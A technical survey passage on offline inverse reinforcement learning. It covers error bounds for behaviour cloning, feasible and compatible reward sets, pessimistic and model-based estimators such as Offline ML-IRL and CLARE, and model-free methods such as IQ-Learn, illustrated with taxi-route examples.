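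The result holds if one of the candidate policies is the expert's and the same parameters govern every step, so that the number of candidates does not grow with H. The loss then grows linearly with H when each step can earn up to 1, and does not grow with H when the total reward has a fixed limit. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, the loss grows quadratically again. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloned policies did not fall further behind the expert, relative to the total reward, as the tasks got longer.

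The guarantees are weaker for a maximum-entropy expert because it is stochastic. Foster and colleagues prove that for stochastic experts, the number of trajectories needed can grow as H² even when all steps share parameters. The loss then shrinks only as 1/√n, and it also depends on how much the actions the expert randomises over differ in value. A softmax expert seldom takes an action that is much worse than the others, which should help, although the theorem uses plain reward and the softmax uses soft values.

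These results weaken a common argument for reward learning, that it avoids the compounding errors of cloning. With a deterministic expert and shared parameters, no method can improve on linear error growth in the worst case, even if it knows the dynamics or can query the expert during training. Knowing the dynamics can still help when each step has its own policy. It may also help when no candidate policy matches the expert exactly, a case this analysis mostly does not cover.

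### Errors in the reward itself

Learning a reward also introduces reward extrapolation error, which cloning doesn't have. This is error in the learned reward on state-action pairs that the log hardly covers. When each pair has its own reward, the likelihood gradient for a pair depends on the difference between the expert's visits to it and the current policy's. If neither visits the pair, the gradient is zero and the reward keeps its starting value. A neural network instead extrapolates from what it learned on other pairs.

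Training with a simulator tends to correct the worst of these errors. If the reward for an unusual manoeuvre is far too high, the current policy starts performing it, and the gradient pushes the reward down. An offline learner must predict which states the policy would reach, using dynamics estimated from the same sparse data. If the estimated dynamics wrongly make the manoeuvre impossible, its reward stays too high.

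Planning then makes matters worse, because it selects actions with high estimated rewards, which tend to be overestimates. Suppose there are 100 actions outside the log, each with a true reward of −1, while the expert's action has a reward of 0. If the estimates for the 100 actions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error will be about 2.5 on average. The highest estimate would then be about 1.5, and the planner would choose that action over the expert's. Planning with a faulty reward therefore steers the policy toward unfamiliar states, which a cloned policy enters by accident.

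The usual remedy is conservatism, which means lowering estimated rewards or values where the log has little data. Judging how much this achieves requires knowing what a learner could establish about the reward from a log with gaps.

### Which rewards the expert could have had

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study gaps in the log when the expert is deterministic and optimal. Their learner has an expert log and a supplementary log. The policy that generated the supplementary log sometimes takes the expert's action in each state the expert visits. There are finitely many states and actions, and every trajectory has H steps.

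Earlier work defined the feasible reward set as the rewards that make the expert optimal in every state. An offline log can't identify this set, because it doesn't include the expert's choices in states the expert never visits. Lazzati and colleagues therefore require only that no other policy has a higher expected return from the starting state. Even this weaker condition depends on dynamics missing from the log, since an action the expert avoided might have led to a better state.

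*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, illustrates the difficulty with a two-step environment. In taxi terms, a driver at a fork always turns left, which leads to a taxi rank. Nobody in either log turns right, and that road might lead to the same rank or to the airport. Consider a reward of 1 at the airport and 0 everywhere else. If the right turn leads to the rank, the driver loses nothing by turning left, so the reward is feasible. If it leads to the airport, the driver has given up a reward of 1, so the reward is not feasible. The logs would look the same in both cases, even if they were infinitely long.

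The learner can nevertheless determine two other sets. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under all dynamics consistent with the logs, and the super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one such dynamics. The true feasible set contains the first and is contained in the second. Lazzati and colleagues prove that these two sets are the tightest bounds a learner can get from the two logs.

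At the fork, a reward of 1 for being at the rank and 0 for everything else belongs to the smaller set, because the driver could not do better by turning right, wherever that road leads. The airport reward belongs only to the larger set. A reward of 1 for turning right and 0 for everything else belongs to neither. The logs therefore rule out some rewards and confirm others, but they leave the airport reward undecided.

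When the expert log is the only data, the smaller set of rewards is rather limited. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in it gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. The log doesn't show where untried actions lead, so an untried action might lead to exactly the same next states as the expert's. The two actions would then differ only in their immediate rewards, so the expert's action must have an immediate reward at least as high.

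This excludes a reward under which the expert gives something up now for a benefit later. For example, if no log shows where the free road goes, the smaller set cannot include a reward under which a cabbie dislikes tolls but pays one to reach a better area. The remaining rewards mostly favour whatever the expert did, so the result is close to behaviour cloning. The paper calls this a "bitter lesson". The limitation disappears for any action whose dynamics the learner knows, provided they differ from those of the expert's action, and a supplementary log can provide that knowledge.

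### What pessimism guarantees

A learner also has to estimate these sets from finite logs. IRLO, the first algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues propose, records which states the expert visits and what the expert does there. It then estimates the dynamics of the state-action pairs in the supplementary log by counting. To test a candidate reward, it works backwards from the last step and computes an upper and a lower bound on the value of each action. For an action with no data, the upper bound uses the best possible next state and the lower bound uses the worst. The algorithm compares these bounds for the expert's action and its alternatives to determine whether the reward belongs to each set.

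With enough data, both estimated sets are close to the true ones with high probability. The expert log only needs to be large enough to include every state the expert visits. If a state appears in 1% of trajectories, a log of about 300 trajectories will include it with 95% probability. The supplementary log has to be larger when more precision is required, because it supplies the dynamics.

Even when IRLO's estimates are close, its smaller set may include rewards that don't belong there, because IRLO treats dynamics estimated from a finite log as exact. The second algorithm, PIRLO, allows for error by considering all dynamics within a margin of the estimates. It puts a reward in the smaller set only if the lowest value of the expert's action under these dynamics is at least as high as the highest value of every alternative. It removes a reward from the larger set only if the highest value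 of the expert's action is below the lowest value of some alternative. With high probability, the true feasible set then contains the smaller estimated set and lies within the larger one, a property Lazzati and colleagues call inclusion monotonicity.

In this form, pessimism guarantees that any reward in the estimated smaller set makes the expert exactly optimal, even if the log is too short to estimate the set accurately. But the reward may not resemble the expert's own, because the smaller set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere and the one that gives 0 for copying the expert and −1 for anything else. PIRLO is therefore more useful for checking an existing reward than for choosing one. The paper that introduced PIRLO demonstrates this use on highway driving data.

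In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) apply pessimism to the reward values themselves. Their learner has trajectories from any policy, with each step labelled with the action the expert would have taken (in an expert log, this is the logged action). The expert is optimal but may randomise between equally good actions. For such an expert, choosing a value function V and a penalty for each action the expert avoids determines a reward, much as choosing V did in the inversion formula. Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), computes this reward with estimated dynamics and subtracts a margin that is larger for state-action pairs with fewer records.

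The guarantee depends on a coverage condition. Let π be the policy whose value the analyst wants to get right, and let b be the policy that produced the log. Zhao and colleagues require

(1/HS) Σ d^π(s,a) / d^b(s,a) ≤ C*

where S is the number of states, the sum runs over all steps and state-action pairs, and d is here the probability of visiting a pair at a given step. If the log comes from the expert and π is the expert's policy, C* is 1. Suppose instead that π visits one pair in each of 100 states, and that the log covers 99 of these pairs as often as π visits them but the last only a thousandth as often. The average ratio is then about 11, so the bound on the amount of data needed is about 11 times as large. If the log omits the last pair entirely, there is no guarantee.

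Under this condition, the estimated reward never exceeds the true one, and the values of π under the two rewards differ by at most ε. The "true" reward here is the one that the same choice of V and penalties would give with exact dynamics, not the expert's actual reward.

These two properties guarantee that a policy planned with the estimated reward is near-optimal under the true one. Let π be optimal under the true reward and π̂ be optimal under the estimate. Because the estimate is never too high, π̂ earns at least as much under the true reward as under the estimate. Under the estimate, π̂ also earns at least as much as π, which earns at most ε less there than under the true reward. So π̂ is within ε of the best possible true return. Without the first property, π̂ might look good only because its reward is overestimated, as in the example with 100 unlogged actions.

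In the argument, the learner finds π̂ in the real environment, but an offline learner can plan only in an estimated one. Lazzati and colleagues also object that RLP is designed to find rewards that make the expert optimal in every state. When coverage is partial, RLP can therefore guarantee only that the expert is nearly optimal, and only if the policy that generated the log is close enough to the expert's. PIRLO avoids this problem by reporting two sets of rewards instead of one.

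### Scoring rewards by degree

A reward is either inside a feasible set or outside it. Suppose an expert offered a muffin, cake and soup picks the muffin. One reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0. Both are infeasible because they favour the cake, but the first comes much closer to explaining the choice. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) therefore score a reward by the expert's shortfall, which is the best possible total under that reward minus the expert's total. The first reward scores 0.01 and the second scores 1, and a lower score means the reward is more compatible with the expert's behaviour. For an expert who makes mistakes, the score measures how far the shortfall lies outside a range the analyst considers plausible.

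Learning the feasible set may require observing the expert in every state, even if the dynamics and rewards have a linear structure. Computing the score requires only the expert's average total reward and the best achievable total reward. With linear structure, a learner that can explore can estimate the score from a number of trajectories that does not depend on the number of states.

Offline, gaps in the log limit how well the score can be estimated, just as they limit the feasible set. At the fork, the airport reward scores 0 if the right turn leads to the rank and 1 if it leads to the airport, so no algorithm can estimate the score reliably. Lazzati and colleagues replace it with the best and worst scores over all dynamics consistent with the logs, here 0 and 1. Their algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, averages the candidate reward over the expert's trajectories. It then computes upper and lower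 bounds on the best achievable total by the same backward method as IRLO, and subtracts the expert's average from each. An analyst who accepts worst scores slightly above zero can keep some rewards in which the expert gives up reward now for more later, even with an expert log alone.

The score depends on the scale of the reward. Halving every number in a reward halves its score, and a reward of zero everywhere gets a perfect score of 0. Scores are therefore comparable only between rewards on a common scale.

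The table lists what each method needs, leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as the permitted error ε shrinks. A is the number of actions, Z is the number of state-action-step combinations the supplementary policy can reach, and m is the smallest probability with which it visits any of them.

| Method | Data needed (trajectories) | Coverage needed | What holds with high probability |
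|---|---|---|---|
| RLP | H⁴S²C*/ε², with the expert's choice marked at each step | Average visit ratio of at most C* | Estimated reward never too high; value of the chosen policy within ε |
| IRLO | Enough expert trajectories to include all the expert's states; H³ZS/ε² supplementary | Supplementary log includes the expert's actions | Estimated smaller and larger sets within ε of the true ones |
| PIRLO | As for IRLO, plus up to H⁶S/(mε²) supplementary | As for IRLO | As for IRLO, and the feasible set lies between the two estimates |
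| CATY-OFF-IRL | H³SA/ε² expert; H⁴S/(mε²) supplementary | None, but gaps widen the range between the scores | Best and worst scores of every reward within ε |

The formulas describe how data needs grow but are of little use for planning a study. For RLP with an expert log alone, Zhao and colleagues reduce the H⁴ factor to H³. With 10 steps, 100 states and an error of 1 in a total of at most 10, the improved bound is still ten million trajectories, ignoring constant factors. All four methods also require a finite number of states and generally need more data as that number grows.

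These theorems assume an optimal expert, but the compatibility score is closely related to the maximum-entropy likelihood, which is also higher for rewards under which the expert could do little better. Gaps in the dynamics therefore affect the likelihood too. For example, under the airport reward, with no discounting and equally many actions available at the rank and the airport, the model gives a left turn at the fork a probability of 50% if the right turn leads to the rank, but only 27% if it leads to the airport. After ten trips on which the driver turned left, the likelihood of the airport reward is nearly 500 times higher in the first case than in the second, and we can't tell from the log which case applies.

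## Estimators that learn a model of the environment

To compute how probable a left turn is under the airport reward, a learner has to assume something about where the right turn leads. Model-based estimators get this assumption by fitting dynamics P̂(s′|s,a) to the logged transitions. They then use the fitted dynamics in place of the real environment to find the best policy for a candidate reward and to compute how often that policy visits each state. Economists developed the basic procedures, and later methods share much of their structure.

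### Two procedures from econometrics

Rust's 1987 nested fixed point method runs one loop inside another. The outer loop searches for the reward parameters θ that make the logged choices most probable. For each candidate θ, the inner loop applies the soft Bellman equation repeatedly until Q converges, which gives the choice probabilities needed to evaluate θ. At γ = 0.99, reducing the worst-case error in Q by a factor of 1,000 takes about 690 iterations, and each new θ requires another run of the inner loop.

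Each round must also cover every state and action. Kang points out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, so ten variables with ten levels each give ten billion states. The inner loop also needs the expected value of the next state, so the analyst must know the dynamics or estimate them first. Su and Judd (2012) avoided the nested loops by optimising the reward parameters and the value function together, with the soft Bellman equation as a constraint, but their method still needs the dynamics.

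Hotz and Miller (1993) removed the inner loop by first estimating the choice probabilities π̂(a|s) from the log. The analyst also assumes an anchor action b with zero reward. As before, V(s) is the discounted total of −log π̂(b|s) for an agent that always takes b. The analyst can estimate this total by simulation, drawing each next state from P̂, and the inversion formula then gives the rewards.

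The simulated agent has to take the anchor action every time. Kang warns that drawing its actions from π̂ instead would mean solving a different equation.

This method takes little compute, but it needs data on states reached by repeating the anchor action many times. If the anchor is leaving a shop without buying, the simulation follows a customer who never buys. At γ = 0.99, it has to follow that customer for about 460 visits before the remaining visits carry less than 1% of the weight. Few real customers go that long without a purchase, so the later steps depend on estimates for states that the log hardly covers.

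Estimating P̂ also gets harder as the number of variables d grows. For a standard nonparametric estimate from N records, Kang gives an error that shrinks like N^(−c/d), where c depends on how smooth the dynamics are. With c = 2, halving the error takes twice the data for two variables and 32 times as much for ten. Hotz and Miller's method therefore avoids a computation that grows exponentially with d, but the amount of data it needs grows exponentially instead.

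### Offline ML-IRL

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, replaced the tables with neural networks and added a penalty for relying on the model where it is uncertain. Their method, Offline ML-IRL (the ML stands for maximum likelihood), learns the dynamics from a supplementary log and the reward from an expert log. For a candidate reward r_θ, it assumes that the expert's policy maximises

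E_P̂[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) + U(sₜ,aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where U is zero or negative, and more negative where the model is less certain. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train several neural networks independently on the logged transitions. Network i predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with covariance matrix Σᵢ(s,a).
2. Set U(s,a) = −maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s,a)‖, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The most uncertain network thus determines the penalty.
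3. Improve the policy for a while inside the model, using r_θ + U as the reward.
4. Draw one trajectory from the expert log, and generate another by running the current policy in the model.
5. Compute the gradient of the discounted reward along each trajectory, and move θ a small step in the direction of the expert's gradient minus the model's.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

Step 3 only partly solves the planning problem, which avoids most of the computation in Rust's inner loop. In the experiments, it consisted of 20 episodes of MOPO, an existing offline reinforcement learning algorithm that also supplied the penalty. The reward has to change slowly enough for the policy to adapt to it.

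The method looks more like Rust's nested fixed point, with estimated dynamics and a shortened inner loop, than like Hotz and Miller's method, because it wraps a likelihood search around a soft planning problem. Kang describes it as essentially a neural version of Hotz and Miller's, because both estimate the dynamics and then alternate between computing values and fitting.

The penalty in step 2 is a rough measure of missing data. Σᵢ is a network's estimate of how much the next state varies, and some of that variation may come from the environment itself. If gusts of wind make a manoeuvre unpredictable, the penalty remains however often the manoeuvre appears in the log. A network can also predict wrongly but estimate a low variance for a manoeuvre that is rare in the log. Differences between the networks' predictions are a more direct sign of missing data, and the theory of Zeng and colleagues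 allows any bounded penalty, including ones based on the ensemble's variance.

### Separating the fit from the model error

The likelihood now involves two sets of dynamics. The expert's states come from the real environment P, but the policy π_θ is optimal in the model P̂. The log-probability of a logged action is therefore

log π_θ(a|s) = r_θ(s,a) + U(s,a) + γ E_P̂[V_θ(s′)] − V_θ(s)

The value terms no longer cancel along a trajectory, because the model's forecast of the next state's value differs from the average value of the states the expert actually reaches. Adding and subtracting γ E_P[V_θ(s′)] at every step collects these differences in one place:

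L(θ) = L̂(θ) + γ/(1 − γ) · E_expert[ E_P̂ V_θ(s′) − E_P V_θ(s′) ]

L̂(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) + U(sₜ,aₜ) ) ] − E[V_θ(s₀)]

The expectation in the first line is over the expert's occupancy. The algorithm maximises the surrogate L̂ instead of L because L contains the unknown P. The gradient of L̂ is the difference in step 5, which does not include U because U does not depend on θ.

The model-error term gives each pair the weight that the expert's occupancy gives it, so an error about a pair the expert never visits adds nothing. Zeng and colleagues bound the gap between L and L̂ by

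γC/(1 − γ) · E_expert[ ‖P̂(·|s,a) − P(·|s,a)‖₁ ]

where C is the largest possible size of V_θ and the norm adds up the absolute differences in probability. They conclude that the transition data need to cover only the pairs the expert visits, not every state and action.

That is enough to make L̂ close to L, but L itself depends on the model because it measures how well the policy that is best in P̂ predicts the expert. Suppose the right turn at the fork leads to the airport, but the model predicts that it leads to the taxi rank. The model-error term is zero at the fork because the log covers the left turn well, yet L and L̂ both overrate the airport reward by the same amount.

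The sample-size theorem of Zeng and colleagues requires a minimum number of records for each state-action pair with positive expert occupancy, which for a maximum-entropy expert means every action in every reachable state. But the bound on the gap depends little on pairs the expert rarely chooses, because they have almost no weight in the average.

The bound is too loose for checking a real model. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, no penalty and γ = 0.99, C is about 169, and an average model error of 0.01 allows L and L̂ to differ by up to 168. For comparison, predicting every action by tossing a coin gives a log-likelihood of −69, and perfect prediction gives 0.

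There is another problem with L̂. Suppose we shape the reward with a potential Φ, using the model's dynamics. The policy in the model stays the same, so L stays the same. But L̂ changes by

γ/(1 − γ) · E_expert[ E_P̂ Φ(s′) − E_P Φ(s′) ]

L̂ increases if Φ is large in the states that the model predicts too often after the expert's actions. Doubling Φ doubles this increase, so L̂ may have no maximum if the reward is unrestricted and the model is imperfect. Zeng and colleagues prevent this by assuming that rewards are bounded, but errors in the model can still determine which reward the algorithm returns when several fit equally well.

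### What the guarantee covers

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, any point where the gradient of L̂ is zero is a global maximum. Zeng and colleagues prove that, given enough transitions, the parameters θ̃ at this maximum satisfy L(θ*) − L(θ̃) ≤ ε with high probability, where θ* maximises L. If the expert's policy is π_θ*, this difference equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's choice probabilities and those of the fitted policy. The divergence measures how much worse the fitted policy predicts the expert's actions than the expert's own probabilities do. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the average divergence is at most 0.01 per step.

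The number of transitions in the theorem grows with the numbers of pairs and states the expert visits and with 1/ε². It also grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 raises it about 12,000-fold.

None of this shows that θ̃ is close to the expert's true reward. In the two-state example, every value of c gives the same choice probabilities, so all those rewards pass with ε = 0. Kang says the method bounds the squared error of the reward, but the theorems in Zeng and colleagues' paper bound only the likelihood gap and, through it, the distance to the expert's policy.

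The condition that the expert's policy is π_θ* is also more restrictive than it looks, because π_θ* is optimal in the estimated environment with the penalty included. A taxi driver, for example, has no reason to avoid streets just because an analyst has few records of them. A flexible reward can adjust to offset the penalty, but a weighted sum of features may not be able to.

The experiments used neural-network rewards, for which the guarantee is weaker. Zeng and colleagues show that the average squared gradient after K updates shrinks like 1/√K, down to a level set by the error in estimating Q. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where small changes in θ no longer improve the fit, though a different θ might fit better.

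### Whether the reward absorbs the penalty

The policy depends on r_θ and the penalty U only through their sum, and some of Zeng and colleagues' proofs treat the sum as a single reward. If a reward r̃ explains the expert in the model without the penalty, then r̃ − U explains the expert equally well with it. Since U is negative, r̃ − U is higher than r̃ exactly where the model is uncertain. An unrestricted reward can therefore cancel the penalty completely, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use r_θ by itself.

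In the two-state example, suppose the model has the right dynamics but is uncertain about R in state 1, so U is −0.5 there and 0 elsewhere. A learner that raises the reward of R in state 1 from its true value of 1 to 1.5 predicts the expert perfectly, because the penalty brings it back down to 1. Planning with the recovered reward but without the penalty gives a policy that picks R 78% of the time in state 0 and 85% in state 1, while the expert picks it 71% of the time in both.

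Training may not cancel the penalty completely. When each state-action pair has its own reward and r_θ starts at zero, the penalised method takes the same gradient steps as an unpenalised one whose reward starts at U. For pairs that neither the expert nor the current policy visits, the gradient is zero, so r_θ + U stays at U and the penalty remains. For pairs the expert visits often, fitting the log tends to undo the penalty. A neural network that takes the state and action as inputs, like the one in the experiments, can also learn to offset U, since U is a function of the same inputs.

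A restricted reward may be unable to offset U, which worsens the fit. In the example, if the reward depends only on the state, the penalty makes the predicted odds of R lower in state 1 than in state 0 by a factor of 1.65, although the expert's odds are the same in both states.

An analyst can test for absorption by fitting the reward twice, with penalties of different strengths, and then planning with each reward without a penalty. If the resulting policies differ, at least one of the rewards has absorbed part of U. The reuse experiment by Zeng and colleagues would not reveal this, because it planned with MOPO, which applies a penalty again.

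### CLARE

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, put the caution into the reward deliberately. Their method also fits an ensemble of dynamics models and alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward. The reward update minimises

Z E_model[r] − E_expert log[r] − E_both logs[β(s,a) r] + Z ψ(r)

The first two terms compare the current policy with the expert, as usual, except that the policy is run in the model. The third term adjusts the reward of each logged state-action pair, from either log, by a weight β(s,a) that can be positive or negative. The function ψ, which is r² in the experiments, stops rewards from growing without limit. Z is 1 plus the average weight.

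With all weights at zero, this is ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning inside the model. Other weights change what the policy tries to match. Yue and colleagues prove that the policy is drawn towards an occupancy proportional to

d_E(s,a) + β(s,a) d_B(s,a)

where d_E is each pair's share of the expert log and d_B its share of the two logs combined. Choosing β therefore amounts to choosing a target for the policy, and they choose it by minimising a bound on how much worse than the expert the policy can be.

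#### The return-gap bound

Let J(π) be the policy's average true reward, weighted by its occupancy, and let all true rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound uses total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For any policy π,

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · e + 2 TV(d̂_π, d_E) + 2 TV(d_E, d_expert)

Here e is the distance between the real and estimated next-state distributions, averaged over the state-action pairs that π visits in the model. The second term compares the policy's occupancy in the model, d̂_π, with the expert log. The third compares the log with the expert's true occupancy, and only more or better expert data can reduce it.

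At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of e is 198, so an average model error of 0.01, or one percentage point, contributes 1.98. No policy can fall short of the expert by more than 2, so this term alone covers nearly the whole possible range. Reducing its contribution to 0.1 would require an average error of about 0.0005.

The factor comes from adding up the model's error over time. Each step can add e to the distance between the predicted and real state distributions, so after h steps the distance is at most h × e. The discounted average of h is γ/(1 − γ), or 99, and rewards span a range of 2. This sum does not cap the distance at its maximum of 1. If the error is at most 0.01 at every pair, a calculation with the cap lowers the result from 1.98 to about 1, which is still half the reward range.

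In continuous environments the bound can become useless. If the real next state is a single point and the model predicts a normal distribution around it, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, however narrow the distribution is. Yue and colleagues prove their results for finite states and actions, and in their experiments they use the bound to guide their choice of weights.

#### The weights

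Let c(s,a) be the model error at the state-action pair (s,a) multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), and let c_min be its smallest value. Moving a small share of the target from a pair to the best-modelled one reduces the first term of the bound by c − c_min per unit moved, but can raise the second by 2 per unit. The move therefore lowers the bound only if c exceeds c_min by more than 2. The optimal target removes the pairs that meet this condition, spreads their share evenly over the best-modelled logged pairs, and leaves the rest of the expert's occupancy unchanged. The weight β is negative on the removed pairs, positive on the best-modelled ones, and zero elsewhere.

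This rule is strict for patient experts. At γ = 0.99, a difference of 2 in c corresponds to a model error of about 0.01. The target therefore excludes an action the expert took if the model predicts its outcome about one percentage point less accurately than that of the best-modelled pair.

The true model error is unknown, so the practical version uses the same estimate as Offline ML-IRL, the norm of the largest predicted covariance. The user chooses a threshold u that separates well-modelled pairs from the others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 expert records and 7,200 of 9,000 supplementary records are within the threshold. The weights then change the target as follows.

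| Records | Number | Target share with β = 0 | Target share with CLARE's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, within u | 800 | 80% | 82% |
| Expert, above u | 200 | 20% | 0% |
| Supplementary, within u | 7,200 | 0% | 18% |
| Supplementary, above u | 1,800 | 0% | 0% |

The supplementary records receive 18% of the target because the model predicts them well, whether or not an expert would have acted that way. Lowering the threshold u makes the method more conservative and excludes more expert records. If 80% of the expert records were above u and 90% of the remaining well-modelled records were supplementary, 72% of the target would come from the supplementary log.

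Zeng and colleagues object that CLARE, by matching all the collected data, makes the learner imitate a poor policy when expert records are few and most of the other data come from that policy. The arithmetic supports them when many expert records are above the threshold u, which is likely if the supplementary log doesn't cover where the expert goes. But the objection doesn't hold in general, because if every expert record is within the threshold, all the weights are zero and the target is the expert log alone.

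The choice of the threshold u therefore matters a good deal. Yue and colleagues rescaled the uncertainty to lie between 0 and 1, tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and, for each experiment, kept the one that scored highest. An analyst who has only logs, with no rewards or simulator, cannot choose u that way.

The practical algorithm departs from the theory in other ways. Its simulated trajectories start at logged states and last only five steps. This limits how much model errors accumulate, but the trajectories do not follow the policy's full discounted occupancy. The algorithm also adds a term that keeps the policy close to logged actions. Yue and colleagues say this term speeds up training but has no theoretical guarantee.

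The return-gap bound contains the true reward but not the learned one, so it concerns imitation, like the guarantee for Offline ML-IRL. The learned reward combines what the expert seems to want with what the model can predict. For example, a driver's rare emergency stop might be above the threshold, in which case CLARE removes it from the target and tends to give it a low reward. That may be sensible when training a policy from the same logs, but the low reward does not measure how much the driver values emergency stops.

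### Pessimistic dynamics and other alternatives

Both methods fit the dynamics first and then hold them fixed. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the reward together with the expert's beliefs about the dynamics. A prior distribution expresses how accurate the analyst expects those beliefs to be. If the analyst expects them to be very accurate, the estimated beliefs must closely match the logged transitions.

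This makes the learner cautious without a separate penalty, because L̂ subtracts V_θ(s₀), the most that any policy could earn in the model. Among dynamics that fit the logged transitions equally well, the likelihood therefore favours those in which the alternatives to the expert's behaviour earn less. Under the airport reward, for example, it favours dynamics in which the unrecorded right turn leads to the rank, because a driver who believed this would have less reason to turn right. A policy trained in such a model has to do well under pessimistic assumptions about unfamiliar actions.

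There is then no U for the reward to absorb, but the expert may not be pessimistic. The driver may know that the right turn leads to the airport and not want to go there. The log is consistent with both this explanation and pessimism, but the two imply different rewards.

*ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness, the use of the log to estimate the expert's occupancy, or how often the expert visits each state. This estimate is wrong if, say, a hospital records only its difficult cases. ROIL avoids the estimate and computes a robust policy by linear programming. It would therefore help with the third term in CLARE's bound, which CLARE cannot reduce, but it aims to imitate the expert, not to estimate the expert's preferences.

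*OffSim* (Ahn and colleagues, 2025) trains the dynamics model and the reward jointly, and encourages high entropy in the model so that policies trained in it explore more. This is nearly the opposite of penalising uncertainty. Exposure to more states may make the learned reward less erratic outside the log. But the reward that explains a given set of choices depends on the expected value of the next state, so a model more random than the real environment can distort the reward.

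### Caution in a policy that can learn

Kang considers conservatism separate from the underlying estimator and possible to add to almost any method. The choice depends on whether the policy can learn after deployment. Penalizing uncertain actions suits a fixed policy because it will keep repeating any mistake. If the policy can learn from the results, trying an uncertain action also provides useful information.

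Suppose a cab will pass the fork ten times. The left turn leads to the rank and earns 0.5 each time. The right turn has a 30% chance of always leading to the airport, which earns 1 each time, and a 70% chance of always leading to a dead end, which earns nothing. A fixed policy should turn left and earn 5, since always turning right would earn only 3 on average. A policy that can adapt should try the right turn once and then keep whichever turn is better, which earns 6.15 on average. A large enough penalty on the right turn would prevent that trial. In a hospital the penalty might still be justified, because one bad trial can do harm that later learning does not repair.

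The case for experimenting is also weaker when the reward itself is learned from a log. By driving down the road, the cab can learn where it leads, but not whether cabbies value being there. If the learned reward for the airport is an extrapolation, the cab could adapt quickly and confidently to the wrong goal.

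## Estimators that do without an environment model

A dynamics model predicts everything about the next state, but the soft Bellman equation uses only one number from that prediction, the expected soft value E[V(s′)]. Model-free estimators skip the rest and learn this number directly. They fit Q to the logged transitions, compute V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), and read off the reward as

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

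Every logged triple contains one sample of the next state, so a learner can estimate the expectation by regressing V(s′) on s and a. For a hospital that records thirty vital signs, this means predicting one number instead of the joint distribution of thirty. A regression that assumes only smoothness still needs exponentially more data as the number of variables grows, so the advantage depends on the values being simple enough for the chosen network or features to represent.

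The likelihood of the logged actions determines only differences in Q between actions in the same state, so the level V(s) in each state has to be set separately. Most methods do this with a squared error.

### The double-sampling problem

Suppose a cab waits at a rank, and the next passenger is equally likely to want a short trip or a long one. The soft values of those two states are 4 and 6, waiting has a known reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The correct Q for waiting is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

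An obvious way to find it is to minimise the squared Bellman error, (r + γE[V(s′)] − Q)², which is zero at the correct Q. But each record contains only one passenger. After a short trip request the apparent error is 3.6 − 4.5 = −0.9, and after a long one it is 0.9. The average square is 0.81, although Q is exactly right. In general,

E[(r + γV(s′) − Q)²] = (r + γE[V(s′)] − Q)² + γ² Var(V(s′))

The variance affects which Q is best because V is computed from Q, so the learner can reduce the variance by making the values of the next states more alike. Suppose the log has 200 records of waiting, and 100 records from each of the two next states, whose own equations give values of exactly 4 and 6. Minimising the total squared error gives values of about 4.45 and 5.55, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.1. The likelihood doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on the level of Q in either state.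 Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, note that the bias remains even with unlimited data.

The name "double sampling" comes from the textbook remedy, which is to draw two independent next states after the same action in the same state and multiply the two errors. The product averages to the square of the mean error. At the rank, the four equally likely products are 0.81, 0.81, −0.81 and −0.81, which average to zero. A simulator can return to the same state and draw again, but a log with detailed states rarely contains the same state twice.

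Another approach is to hold the target r + γV(s′) fixed while fitting Q, then recompute the target and fit again. Each round is an ordinary regression, and the best prediction is the correct average. However, Kang and colleagues cite a warning by Jiang and Xie (2024) that such methods can diverge even with infinite data and a function class that contains the right answer.

### Changing variables from reward to Q

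IQ-Learn, which Garg and co-authors introduced in 2021, starts from the usual maximum-entropy objective, the expert's earnings minus the most that any policy could earn. It then subtracts a penalty on the reward. Maximising this over rewards would normally require solving a planning problem for each candidate. But every reward has exactly one Q, and every Q corresponds to exactly one reward, so the learner can search over Q instead. The reward becomes Q − γE[V(s′)], the best achievable value becomes the log-sum-exp of Q, and the planning problem disappears:

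J(Q) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ φ( Q(sₜ,aₜ) − γE[V(sₜ₊₁)] ) ] − E[V(s₀)]

The function φ contains the penalty. A common choice is φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where a smaller α penalises large rewards more heavily. The last term needs only starting states. It also equals the expert's average of Σₜ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)), a form that uses every logged transition. No term requires a trajectory from the current policy, so the method works offline.

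Without the penalty, φ(x) = x and the values cancel along each trajectory, as they did in the likelihood. J(Q) then becomes the expected discounted sum of log π_Q(aₜ|sₜ), which is the behaviour cloning objective. On an expert log, anything IQ-Learn adds to behaviour cloning therefore comes from the penalty or the choice of network.

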